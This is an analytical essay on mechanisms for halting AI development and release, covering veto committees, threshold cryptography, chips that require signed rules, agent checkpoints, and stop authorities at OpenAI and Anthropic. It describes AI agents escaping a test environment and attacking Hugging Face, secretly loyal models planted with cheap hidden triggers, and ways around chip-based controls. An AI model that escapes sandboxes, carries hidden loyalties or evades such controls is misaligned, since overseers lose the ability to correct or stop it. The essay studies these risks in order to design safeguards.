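*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) addresses AI research that ends up in weapons or mass surveillance. It proposes a more conventional approach, in which universities and other institutions would set up committees that could veto the transfer or deployment of research, but not the research itself or its publication. The rules would list the grounds for a veto in advance, such as use in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

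In the proposal's sample charter, any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative can ask for a review. The committee decides within 30 days and publishes its reasons. Researchers can appeal to a separate board, and the committee reconsiders each veto every year. The proposal also calls for legal protection against retaliation, which would help with Madison's worry that a weak body might not dare to use its veto.

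The committee has eight members, and a veto needs five votes. A four-four split therefore lets the transfer go ahead. So does a failure to decide in time, unless the charter says otherwise. Three of the members are faculty researchers and one is a legal expert. If the university also employs the lawyer, its staff hold four seats, enough to defeat any veto. A stronger design would give more seats to outsiders, or suspend the transfer until the committee had voted.

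Publication and transfer are also hard to separate in AI, because a veto on transferring a model's weights has little effect once the developer has published them. The proposal is not entirely consistent about the distinction, since one of its sample funding conditions requires the committee to review research before publication. Applying the veto to the publication of weights, but not of papers, would keep most of the protection for open inquiry.

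Sahoo and colleagues point to ethics boards in medical research as evidence that binding refusal can work. These boards can stop a study before it begins, and institutions that lack a functioning one can lose federal funding. But the boards review risks to participants and have no say over how others later use the results. Judging whether a general-purpose model will end up in a weapon is much less certain.

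The paper's mathematical model adds little support. With its default settings, a chain of six actors who share responsibility can enforce only about 13 per cent of it. Adding a veto raises the figure to 100 per cent, but only because the model assumes that a veto is perfectly enforceable. Whether a real committee could enforce its decisions depends on its legal powers and on who controls the AI model.

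### Deadlock, favours and emergencies

The most common objection to sharing power in this way is that nothing will get done. Sahoo and colleagues reply that a review lasting 30 to 60 days is short compared with research that takes years. That is reasonable for a university project, but AI companies can release several models in a year, so a two-month delay may matter a great deal to them. A better reply is that delay is justified when a mistake would be hard to undo, and that routine decisions can require fewer parties to agree.

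Tsebelis argues that when a political system is too deadlocked to change its policies, judges and officials may start making policy themselves, and the government or even the whole regime may fall. Companies or governments would likewise be tempted to bypass an AI oversight board that could never reach a decision. Setting a deadline and a default decision in advance makes this less likely, because the default takes effect if the board is still divided at the deadline.

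Keyholders may also sell their consent. If a release is worth $50 million to a developer and needs approval from all five keyholders, each can demand a large part of that sum. Requiring only three approvals weakens each keyholder's position, because the developer can go to another keyholder. But it also makes bribery cheaper. At $5 million a vote, a corrupt developer would pay $15 million instead of $25 million to get a harmful release approved.

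Keyholders can also trade votes. In *Simple Majority Voting*, Buchanan and Tullock treat vote-trading as central to politics, because the same people make one decision after another. Two AI companies with seats on a board could approve each other's models in turn. Companies that need approval for their own releases should therefore not hold keys, and keyholders should have to explain each vote in writing.

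Some bargaining is useful. Aarne and Petrie note that the power to hold up an agreement could help a group of states win stronger safety rules or a fairer share of the benefits. A board could let keyholders ask only for conditions that reduce the risk of the release in question.

Emergencies are the hardest case, because waiting for several approvals can cause harm. A government might need an unreleased model immediately to defend hospitals against a cyberattack. Two of five keyholders could be allowed to permit a specific use for 72 hours, with the full board reviewing it afterwards. At the error rates used above, two-of-five approval lets 8.1 per cent of harmful actions through, so the permission should cover only uses that people can reverse. A leader planning to seize power would also have a reason to declare an emergency, so any extension should need at least as many approvals as an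 ordinary release.

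## Keys and chips that enforce joint approval

A board of keyholders can vote against releasing a model, but a developer that holds the weights can release it anyway and accept the penalty. Joint approval binds such a developer only if it cannot act without the other parties. Armed forces faced the same problem with nuclear weapons, because punishing an unauthorised launch afterwards would be too late.

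### Two people, two keys

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present during work on nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) says the rule is meant to stop anyone acting alone from carrying out an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The Air Force also requires each person to know the task well enough to "promptly detect an incorrect act" by the other.

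*Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that American missile silos enforce the rule through physical design as well as regulation. The two officers in a Minuteman missile crew first compare a launch order with a code from a safe that has two locks, only one of which each officer can open. They then turn two keys at once, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew, in another launch centre, normally has to do the same.

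Dual-key control prevents either of two governments from using a weapon without the other. When Britain hosted American Thor missiles around 1960, a British officer held the key that began a launch and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming until somebody enters a code that higher command controls. It guards against thieves and against a unit that acts without orders. US Air Force doctrine lists such locks and the two-person rule as separate safeguards.

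These controls have known weaknesses. Two people can plot together, or one can force the other. Crews may break the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security, so somebody could fake an emergency. A coded lock offers little protection if the code is easy to guess. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said commanders kept the code at eight zeros until 1977, but the Air Force denies this. Two people can also make the same mistake. In August 2007, Air Force crews in North Dakota mistook six nuclear-armed cruise missiles for unarmed ones, loaded them onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. Several people had skipped checks, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

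Requiring two engineers to approve any copying of a model's weights protects against a rogue colleague but does little against a chief executive who can dismiss them both. At least one key therefore has to belong to someone the chief executive does not control. Similarly, a nuclear launch crew checks that an order is genuine, not whether the president should have given it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975.

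### Splitting a secret

Model weights are data, so protecting them takes more than a physical lock. A developer can encrypt them and divide the decryption key among several parties. Cutting the key in half works poorly, because each holder learns half of it and losing either half makes the key unusable. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method. In a simple version, the secret is the height at which a straight line starts, and each party receives a different point further along the line. Any two parties can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret, but one party can't, because many lines pass through a single point.

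Here is a small example using arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is 7. The dealer, who creates the shares, picks a slope at random, in this case 3, and hides the secret in:

f(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*

The first holder gets f(1) = 10. The second gets f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and the third gets f(3) = 16, which is 5. Suppose the first and third holders combine their shares. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3 the line changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so its slope is 6 / 2 = 3. The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7. The other two pairs of holders also get 7.

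The first holder alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, or any of nine other possibilities. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, each is equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. Real keys are much larger numbers, with dozens of digits. To require three holders instead of two, the dealer uses a curve with an *x*² term, which takes three points to determine.

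A dishonest holder can corrupt the result. If the second holder submits 3 instead of 2, combining it with the first holder's share gives the wrong secret, 6. Adding the third share would reveal that a share was false, because the three points would not lie on one line, but it would not reveal who had lied. Identifying a single liar takes four shares.

The dealer also knows the whole secret, and so does any computer that puts the shares together. Whoever controls that computer can keep the key and never ask for approval again. Threshold signatures avoid this for approvals because each holder uses a share to make part of a digital signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the key. They don't solve the problem for model weights, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

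### When a keyholder gives different answers

When several parties must act on the same decision, one of them may tell the others different things. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this in 1982 as the problem of Byzantine generals, who must attack a city together even though some are traitors.

Suppose three overseers, Anna, Ben and Carl, must agree on whether to stop a model. Ben tells Anna to stop it, but Carl says that Ben told him to let it run. Either Ben sent two different messages or Carl is lying, and Anna can't tell which. With a fourth overseer, the honest ones can compare reports and follow the majority. To tolerate *f* liars without signed messages, the number of parties *n* must satisfy:

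*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

It therefore takes four parties to tolerate one liar and seven to tolerate two. If everyone signs messages in a way nobody can forge, Carl has to show Ben's signed message, and two contradictory signed messages expose Ben. Honest parties can then agree however many liars there are, as long as messages arrive within a known time. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, the same minimums apply even with signatures.

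The bound matters when several computers each keep a record of a decision, such as a list of withdrawn approvals, and no computer's record overrides the others. If a single chip collects and counts the signatures, the decision happens in one place and the bound doesn't matter. But a party could still sign two conflicting orders and send them to different chips.

### Control of the weights

Suppose a developer, an auditor and a regulator each hold a share of the key to a model's weights, and any two shares are enough to decrypt them. The developer can't decrypt the weights alone, but the auditor and the regulator can do so without it. The developer could prevent this by encrypting the weights a second time with a key that only it holds. Every decryption would then need the developer and at least one outsider.

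If the developer decrypts the weights on an ordinary server after the first joint approval, its staff can copy them, and later refusals won't stop the developer from using the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes encrypting a model so that only specific, tamper-resistant chips can decrypt it, and only while agreed safeguards are running. The chips would never release the weights in readable form. A secure enclave could serve a similar purpose.

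The protection has to begin before training, because a developer that trains a model on ordinary chips already has a readable copy. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that once such a copy exists, others can train the model further or combine it with other models. Splitting the key afterwards would protect against future thieves, but not against the developer.

### Changes to a running model

A developer can also change how a model behaves without copying it, by replacing the weights with a new version or by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee thinks the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model into general use inside a company would probably be to give it an impressive new ability that persuades colleagues to adopt it, because breaking into the servers would be difficult.

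Training such a model might be cheap. Researchers have planted a simple hidden trigger with about 10 million tokens of training data, which Banerjee prices at about $30. If a sophisticated loyalty took a hundred times as much data, it would cost about $3,000, too little for anyone to notice in a budget. A better time for a check is when the company decides to make a model its main one. Banerjee recommends sign-off by several independent teams, a log that nobody can alter and regular outside audits. Edits to the system prompt should also need approval, and the staff who test for misalignment should be able to read the prompt and its history.

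A company could enforce joint approval by setting its servers to load only weights and prompts whose fingerprints the required parties have signed. If an executive swapped in an unsigned file, the servers would reject it. A company may have to undo a bad change quickly, so going back to an earlier approved version should not need new signatures unless the signers have withdrawn that version.

The signatures prove only that the signers approved the file. Banerjee describes research in which one model passed a preference to another through seemingly unrelated training data. An auditor could read all the data and see nothing wrong. So far the research has shown this for simple traits, such as a favourite animal, and a complex loyalty may be much harder to transmit. But few people who sign off AI models could meet the Air Force's standard of promptly detecting an incorrect act. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke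 and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that technical controls offer little protection unless somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to use them. Signers should therefore have their own test results, and the right to withhold a signature until they do.

### Chips that need permission

Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, so controlling them could prevent a forbidden training run. One proposed system, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), adds a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world to check what the chip is doing. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone tries to open it, the system erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

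The guarantee processor would install new rules only if at least *k* of the agreed parties had signed them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for this check. The processor computes a fingerprint of the proposed rules, then counts the valid signatures, ignoring any from outside the agreed parties and counting each party only once. Routine adjustments could need fewer signatures than a complete rewrite.

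An update could also change who may sign the next one. A group that captured *k* keys could use them to remove everyone else, so changing the list of signers should require the highest threshold. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that resist quantum computers, since anyone who could forge signatures could approve their own rules.

The chips' owner controls what reaches them and could block a stop command. FlexHEG chips would therefore need a licence that expires, so the signers could stop a chip by declining to renew its licence. The licence would also set the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run, so an owner could not avoid a new rule by never installing it. Somebody could carry the licence by hand to a data centre with no internet connection.

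Waiting for a licence to expire is a slow way to stop a chip. With three-month licences, a chip renewed the day before the signers decided to stop it could run for almost three more months. OpenAI's agents organised their attack on Hugging Face within days. Shorter licences would help, but would mean more work for operators and more shutdowns caused by late renewals. Licences are better suited to controlling long training runs than to stopping a system in an emergency.

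A limit on the size of a training run is difficult to enforce because thousands of chips share the work. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each chip attaches a list to the data it sends, showing how many operations every contributing chip has performed. The receiving chip keeps the highest figure for each chip. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 and sends it back. If the chips sent only a running total, the first chip would add its 2,000 operations again and get 5,000. The list gives the correct total of 3,000.

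A developer might get around the limit by training a model up to it, taking the model off the chips and loading it again as if it were new data. One remedy is to impose a waiting period before the chips can use outside data. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a training run of ten times the limit would take at least 30 months. A developer could also build a large system out of many small models, each under the limit. Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than one large model, but they have no complete solution.

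### Should each state have a veto?

In the simplest international version, every major state must sign each set of rules, so each has a veto. Aarne and Petrie see two main arguments for this. First, the rules would reflect real agreement about danger rather than one group's politics. Second, if only *k* of *n* states had to sign, they might slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or force that rival to share its technology. Powerful states would probably refuse to join without a veto.

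Some might even welcome a veto over renewing the rules, which would let one state halt AI development everywhere. Aarne and Petrie think such a veto could be justified because AI development might endanger everyone. The veto would be more practical if the chips used for research were separate from those running hospitals and other essential services.

However, vetoes lead to delay, lax rules and blackmail, and a supermajority could restrain a single state trying to dominate the others. Smaller states could share one signature as a bloc, which would give them some influence without adding dozens of vetoes.

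A fallback ruleset would make it easier for a state to accept rules it could not veto. If a chip's regular rules expired, the chip would still allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, as well as specific tasks approved in advance, such as running a particular model with its safeguards. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. But nobody could reliably make owners install a correction to the fallback, so a loophole in it might be permanent. A model that the fallback approved forever might also turn out to be dangerous.

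Letting a majority extend old rules creates an opportunity to cheat. Some states could publicly sign stricter rules and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for use in a few of their own data centres. The chips there would accept the extension because its signatures would be valid and the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a tamper-resistant device that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting orders. Chips could also report which rules they are running, although a state might claim that missing chips had been lost in transit.

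Chips could instead report what they do without enforcing any rules. A state that caught another cheating could then respond at once, whereas enforced limits on its own chips would hold it back while the cheater built up a lead. Aarne and Petrie judge that reporting alone would probably make an agreement between great powers more stable. Reporting alone would do little against a terrorist group, which has less to fear from retaliation.

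### Ways around the chips

Relying on one chip supplier gives inspectors fewer factories to watch, but the supplier, or a government pressuring it, could build in a secret way around the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each make a guarantee processor, and that the chip lock if the two processors' outputs differ. They also suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. In their example, overhead rises from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. Other countries could trust the result as long as the two blocs did not collude.

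Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one altered chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1 per cent chance if there were ten. Sampling therefore works best against a state that needs many altered chips to train a model in secret, whereas one altered chip might be enough to smuggle out the weights of a finished model.

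A determined government could probably defeat the enclosure as well. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne knew of four devices on sale with the highest rating under an American standard for protecting cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but Petrie and Aarne thought nation-states likely could. Protecting AI chips is harder, because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat and the enclosure has to let it escape. Seals and cameras may be enough to detect tampering on a large scale, but they would not stop a state willing to break the agreement openly.

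Chips already sold would remain outside the system. Petrie and Aarne estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the new parts to all leading designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced work. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between September 2030 and late 2034. Better training methods could shorten the scheme's useful life by letting developers train dangerous models on older or fewer chips.

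### Checkpoints for AI agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which applies joint approval to individual actions by AI agents. Each agent is registered to a person or company that is responsible for it. A checkpoint attached to the agent checks each significant action against machine-readable contracts and laws, then allows it, blocks it or refers it elsewhere.

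The parties compare their records after most actions, but for some, such as a payment above a set amount, they can require joint approval in advance. The credential needed for the action is split into shares, each held by a separately run checkpoint. A checkpoint contributes its share only if its own check allows the action, and the action goes ahead only when enough shares have been combined. The threshold is at least two shares and can be set high enough to require every party. In a military system, a commander and a legal officer might both have to approve a class of attack.

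Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. The ruler held one half and a commander the other, and the commander needed both to mobilise fifty or more armoured troops, unless beacon fires signalled an emergency. They also cite the story of a general who doubted an order because the circumstances looked wrong, even though the two halves matched. The prince who brought the order was using a stolen tally.

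AULA has the same weakness. A completed action proves that enough checkpoints approved it, but the people behind them may have done so without thinking or by secret agreement. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge both problems and have not yet written a full account of the attacks the system should withstand.

The checkpoints also help only when an action needs their credential. A bank can refuse a payment that lacks the required shares, but an agent that breaks into a server through a software flaw needs no one's approval, and an operator can run an unregistered agent on its own machines. AULA could make ordinary business between agents safer, but it could not prevent an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face.

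### What exists in 2026

The cryptography is mature, but the systems that would bind a powerful developer or state are still designs.

| Safeguard | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two-person rule and coded locks for nuclear weapons | In use for decades |
| Secret sharing and threshold signatures | In use for other purposes, such as protecting cryptographic keys |
| Chips that run only signed software, and secure enclaves | On sale, with known physical attacks |
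| Outside parties holding a share of the key to a leading model's weights | Possible with existing cryptography, but a proposal |
| FlexHEG chips, with rules signed by several states | A design |
| AULA's joint checkpoints | In simulation, with no results published yet |

Some of the missing parts could arrive sooner as additions to existing hardware. Petrie and Aarne prefer to start with the network card that connects an AI chip to others, because another company can make a replacement and most of the work the chips share passes through it. They proposed a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. A manufacturer could act faster still by changing the built-in software of existing chips so that they need a new licence at regular intervals. This version would be one of the easiest to break, because an attacker with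 physical access might defeat it by disturbing the chip's voltage as the chip checks the licence's signature.

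## Who inside an AI company can stop it

Chips that cannot run without outside signatures are still only designs, so in 2026 halting a training run, a release or a running AI system depends mostly on people inside the company. A recognised power to do this is called a stop authority. Its strength depends on who appoints its holder, what information the holder receives, what the holder can halt, and who can overrule or dismiss them. It also matters whether anyone has used the power, because an untested one may fail. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, and had to reverse the decision within five days.

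### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the business, chose its own members and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors exercised their legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

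Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Much of the case against him came from senior staff. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, using material from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

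Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned. Many also stood to lose money if a planned sale of employee shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, fell through. The directors gave staff almost no details to justify the dismissal, and Sutskever himself changed sides and signed the letter. Late on November 21 the board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

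OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive but could not make employees stay and work for his successor. If they had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued much the same research outside the board's authority. Employees and Microsoft together had what Tsebelis would call a veto, although OpenAI's rules did not give them one.

The episode is weaker evidence about stopping a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also began with their most drastic option. Staff might have accepted a smaller step, such as a month's delay to one release, if the board had given a clear reason.

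### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the change in court to protect the nonprofit's assets. Both agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted conditions, which Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out in a statement of no objection and California's, Rob Bonta, in a memorandum of understanding. The main ones on safety were:

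- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings.
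- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee has real authority to stop releases. That authority is less suited to the danger that appeared in the summer of 2026, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The committee also oversees how the company develops models, so it could have demanded better safeguards for the tests, but only if somebody had told it about the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues relay a United Nations panel's finding that engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The two employees who warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest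 models sent their warning to executives.

The committee's independence is also limited. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. At the time of the restructuring, the other three members also sat on the company's board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the 2023 crisis, argued in an interview with Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained now than they were then. According to the article, Altman selected the current board, which includes nearly every Foundation director. The attorneys general allowed this overlap, since their condition lets six members of an eight-person board hold both posts.

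Fried does not expect the current directors to do anything extreme soon, but he thinks people should judge such a structure over decades and consider that later directors may be less agreeable. Boards can usually replace the members of their own committees, so a future Foundation board could appoint people who never halt anything. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI broke its commitments, but a committee that approved every release might not break any.

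Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had met certain conditions. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has delayed several models or approved them all. Rosenbacke and his co-authors would rather a company admit "we have not yet stopped anything" than describe a process. OpenAI could publish the number of delays without revealing technical secrets.

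### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of its directors. The Trust has five seats, and Anthropic designed it so that the trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms, so investors and executives do not appoint them directly.

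Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the listing divided votes among several classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | What they vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
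| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including elections for the directors the Trust does not choose |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |

The Trust cannot halt a model itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, the trustees would first have to hear about it, then persuade the directors they had elected or replace them. Those directors would have to outvote the rest of the board and order the chief executive to stop it. That could work against a policy the trustees had opposed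 for months, but it would probably be too slow for a model due out next week.

Anthropic says the trustees advise the board and the company's leaders as well as selecting directors. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another senior officer decided whether a model was safe enough to train further or release. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before going ahead. This gave the trustees a chance to object, but the evidence came from the people whose decision they were reviewing.

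The Trust's right to fill a majority of board seats does not guarantee it a majority of votes. In early October 2026 the Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four was vacant, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the two groups had disagreed about a release, he would have had the deciding vote.

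The Trust's power also depends on who can change its rules. Its outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders could not check the exact conditions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust if they act together. The founders include the company's chief executive and president, so one of the two groups needed to overrule the Trust includes people it is meant to check.

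Needing the employees' agreement gives some protection, because staff could refuse if they believed the founders were removing the Trust to release something dangerous. But employees usually own shares in their company and may trust its leaders more than they trust five outsiders. When OpenAI's staff had to choose between the board and the chief executive, nearly all chose the chief executive.

The founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use the share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust's influence should grow as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic eventually, but thinks it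 looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Anthropic's trustees may be good at judging people and institutions, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous. In October 2026 they were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant. Two early trustees who had worked on AI safety, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had left. Adding an AI safety specialist would help, as would money to hire technical staff who do not report to the company's executives.

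Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from needing an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. It also reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, were both directors the Trust had elected.

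The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, but it has not publicly removed one or forced the company to delay a model. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". The directors' legal duty to balance profit against that benefit adds little pressure, because they have wide discretion in doing so and Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce it.

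OpenAI's committee is more useful for an urgent decision because it can halt a release directly, but Anthropic's trustees are more independent of management because they do not sit on the company's board. In a stronger design, people selected in the same way as Anthropic's trustees would have direct power to stop a release, a training run or an internal test.

### Evaluators with employee-level access

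In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies needed to improve their most advanced models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

A permanent evaluator would address some of the problems in earlier investigations. METR's staff and their colleague from Redwood Research had a few days at OpenAI and an agreed list of questions. A permanent evaluator could attend meetings, notice an unexplained change in a training run and ask an engineer about it that afternoon. A company would also find it harder to prepare a favourable selection of records for someone who was there every day.

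By late October the promise was still mostly a plan. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's listing documents to mean that the company would bring in the evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, came closer to this kind of access than earlier reviews. But the work must have begun before the September promise, and METR did not see the unreleased models that an employee might have worked on. Independent teams have also attacked both companies' systems for monitoring AI agents, but each exercise had a fixed scope and an end date.

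Rosenbacke and colleagues argued in October that such evaluators could observe a company but not stop it. An evaluator who learned that a company planned to release a model despite a serious warning could object, or perhaps publish, but the company could still release it. The researchers found that none of the companies had said who outside the company could stop it.

An evaluator with no formal power might still prevent some releases if it could speak freely to the board, a regulator or the public, because executives would have to answer its warnings. But an evaluator whose access the company can end would face the same pressure METR did.

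### A supervisor who can halt the work

The paper proposes replacing the embedded evaluator with a supervisor. An independent team would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. One member, who would not report to the chief executive and whom the company could not dismiss, would have the authority to order a stop. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, because pooled fees would protect the team's independence as they do an auditor's.

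A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, and then to an independent body outside it, with a deadline at each stage. If these steps failed, the supervisor could halt any of three things:

- the start of a training run above a published limit on computing power;
- the release of a model above a published level of capability;
- the use of autonomous AI agents outside a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing.

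These powers go further than those of OpenAI's committee because they cover training and agents used internally. Power over training could have an effect months before a release, while the company still had time to change its plans. Power over internal agents would have been relevant at OpenAI in July, although the agents there escaped from their test environment without anyone deciding to let them out. The powers should therefore also cover tests whose isolation has failed.

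If each of the three stages took up to a week, a supervisor might wait three weeks before acting, while OpenAI's agents shared their messages and attacked Hugging Face within days. Rosenbacke and his co-authors suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend. The company would have the right to a fast appeal, and the supervisor would have to record why it decided to act or not to act. Those records would help reveal a supervisor who had stopped objecting.

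A company could weaken the scheme without openly rejecting it. It might set the capability limit so high that no model reached it, or exclude its most sensitive projects from the supervisor's access. The paper recommends asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension. The supervisor would still depend on the company's engineers to explain what they were seeing, and many people qualified for the job have worked for an AI company or may want to. Fixed terms, and a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at the company, would reduce this dependence but could not remove it.

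The independent body doesn't exist yet, and appointing its members would raise the same questions as appointing the supervisor. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. The paper's proposal is still clearer about who would act after a disagreement than the companies' promises are.

As a smaller first step, the paper suggests that a company could publish a map showing who can stop each type of decision, who can override them, and who is told about the override. The company could also publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule about what the team must finish before the next step. A company that begins training a new model while serious questions about the last one remain open is building up what the paper calls "review debt". These disclosures would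 not stop a determined executive, but they would make it obvious when nobody had the power to do so.

### What bank supervision shows

Amodei pointed to bank supervision as a model for embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors work closely with the banks they watch, but they are paid by the state or through a levy on the industry. They can start with a question, then issue a warning, then an order, and finally restrict a bank's business or withdraw its licence. Because bankers know that an order can follow a warning, most problems are resolved in the early steps.

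Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house, which examined members when rumours spread about them, published what it found and could suspend or expel them. Rosenbacke and his co-authors cite this as evidence that oversight can begin with a contract between companies and be written into law later. The banks had a strong reason to cooperate, though, because panic about one could spread to the rest within days. AI companies share a reputation to some extent, but a scandal at one may also send customers to its rivals.

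The paper's example of failure is Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had broad powers, used many of them and raised concerns for years. FINMA says it carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. But it never used its strongest powers to force a solution in time. In March 2023, after customers had withdrawn huge sums, the authorities arranged over a single weekend for rival bank UBS to take over Credit Suisse.

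FINMA had information and legal authority, and its staff were not on the bank's payroll. It may have hesitated partly because its strongest measures were so drastic. Closing a large international bank can cause the panic a supervisor wants to prevent, and officials can always hope that one more warning will work. FINMA also could not fine the bank, and it later asked for the power to do so. A supervisor with few options between a warning and closure may keep issuing warnings.

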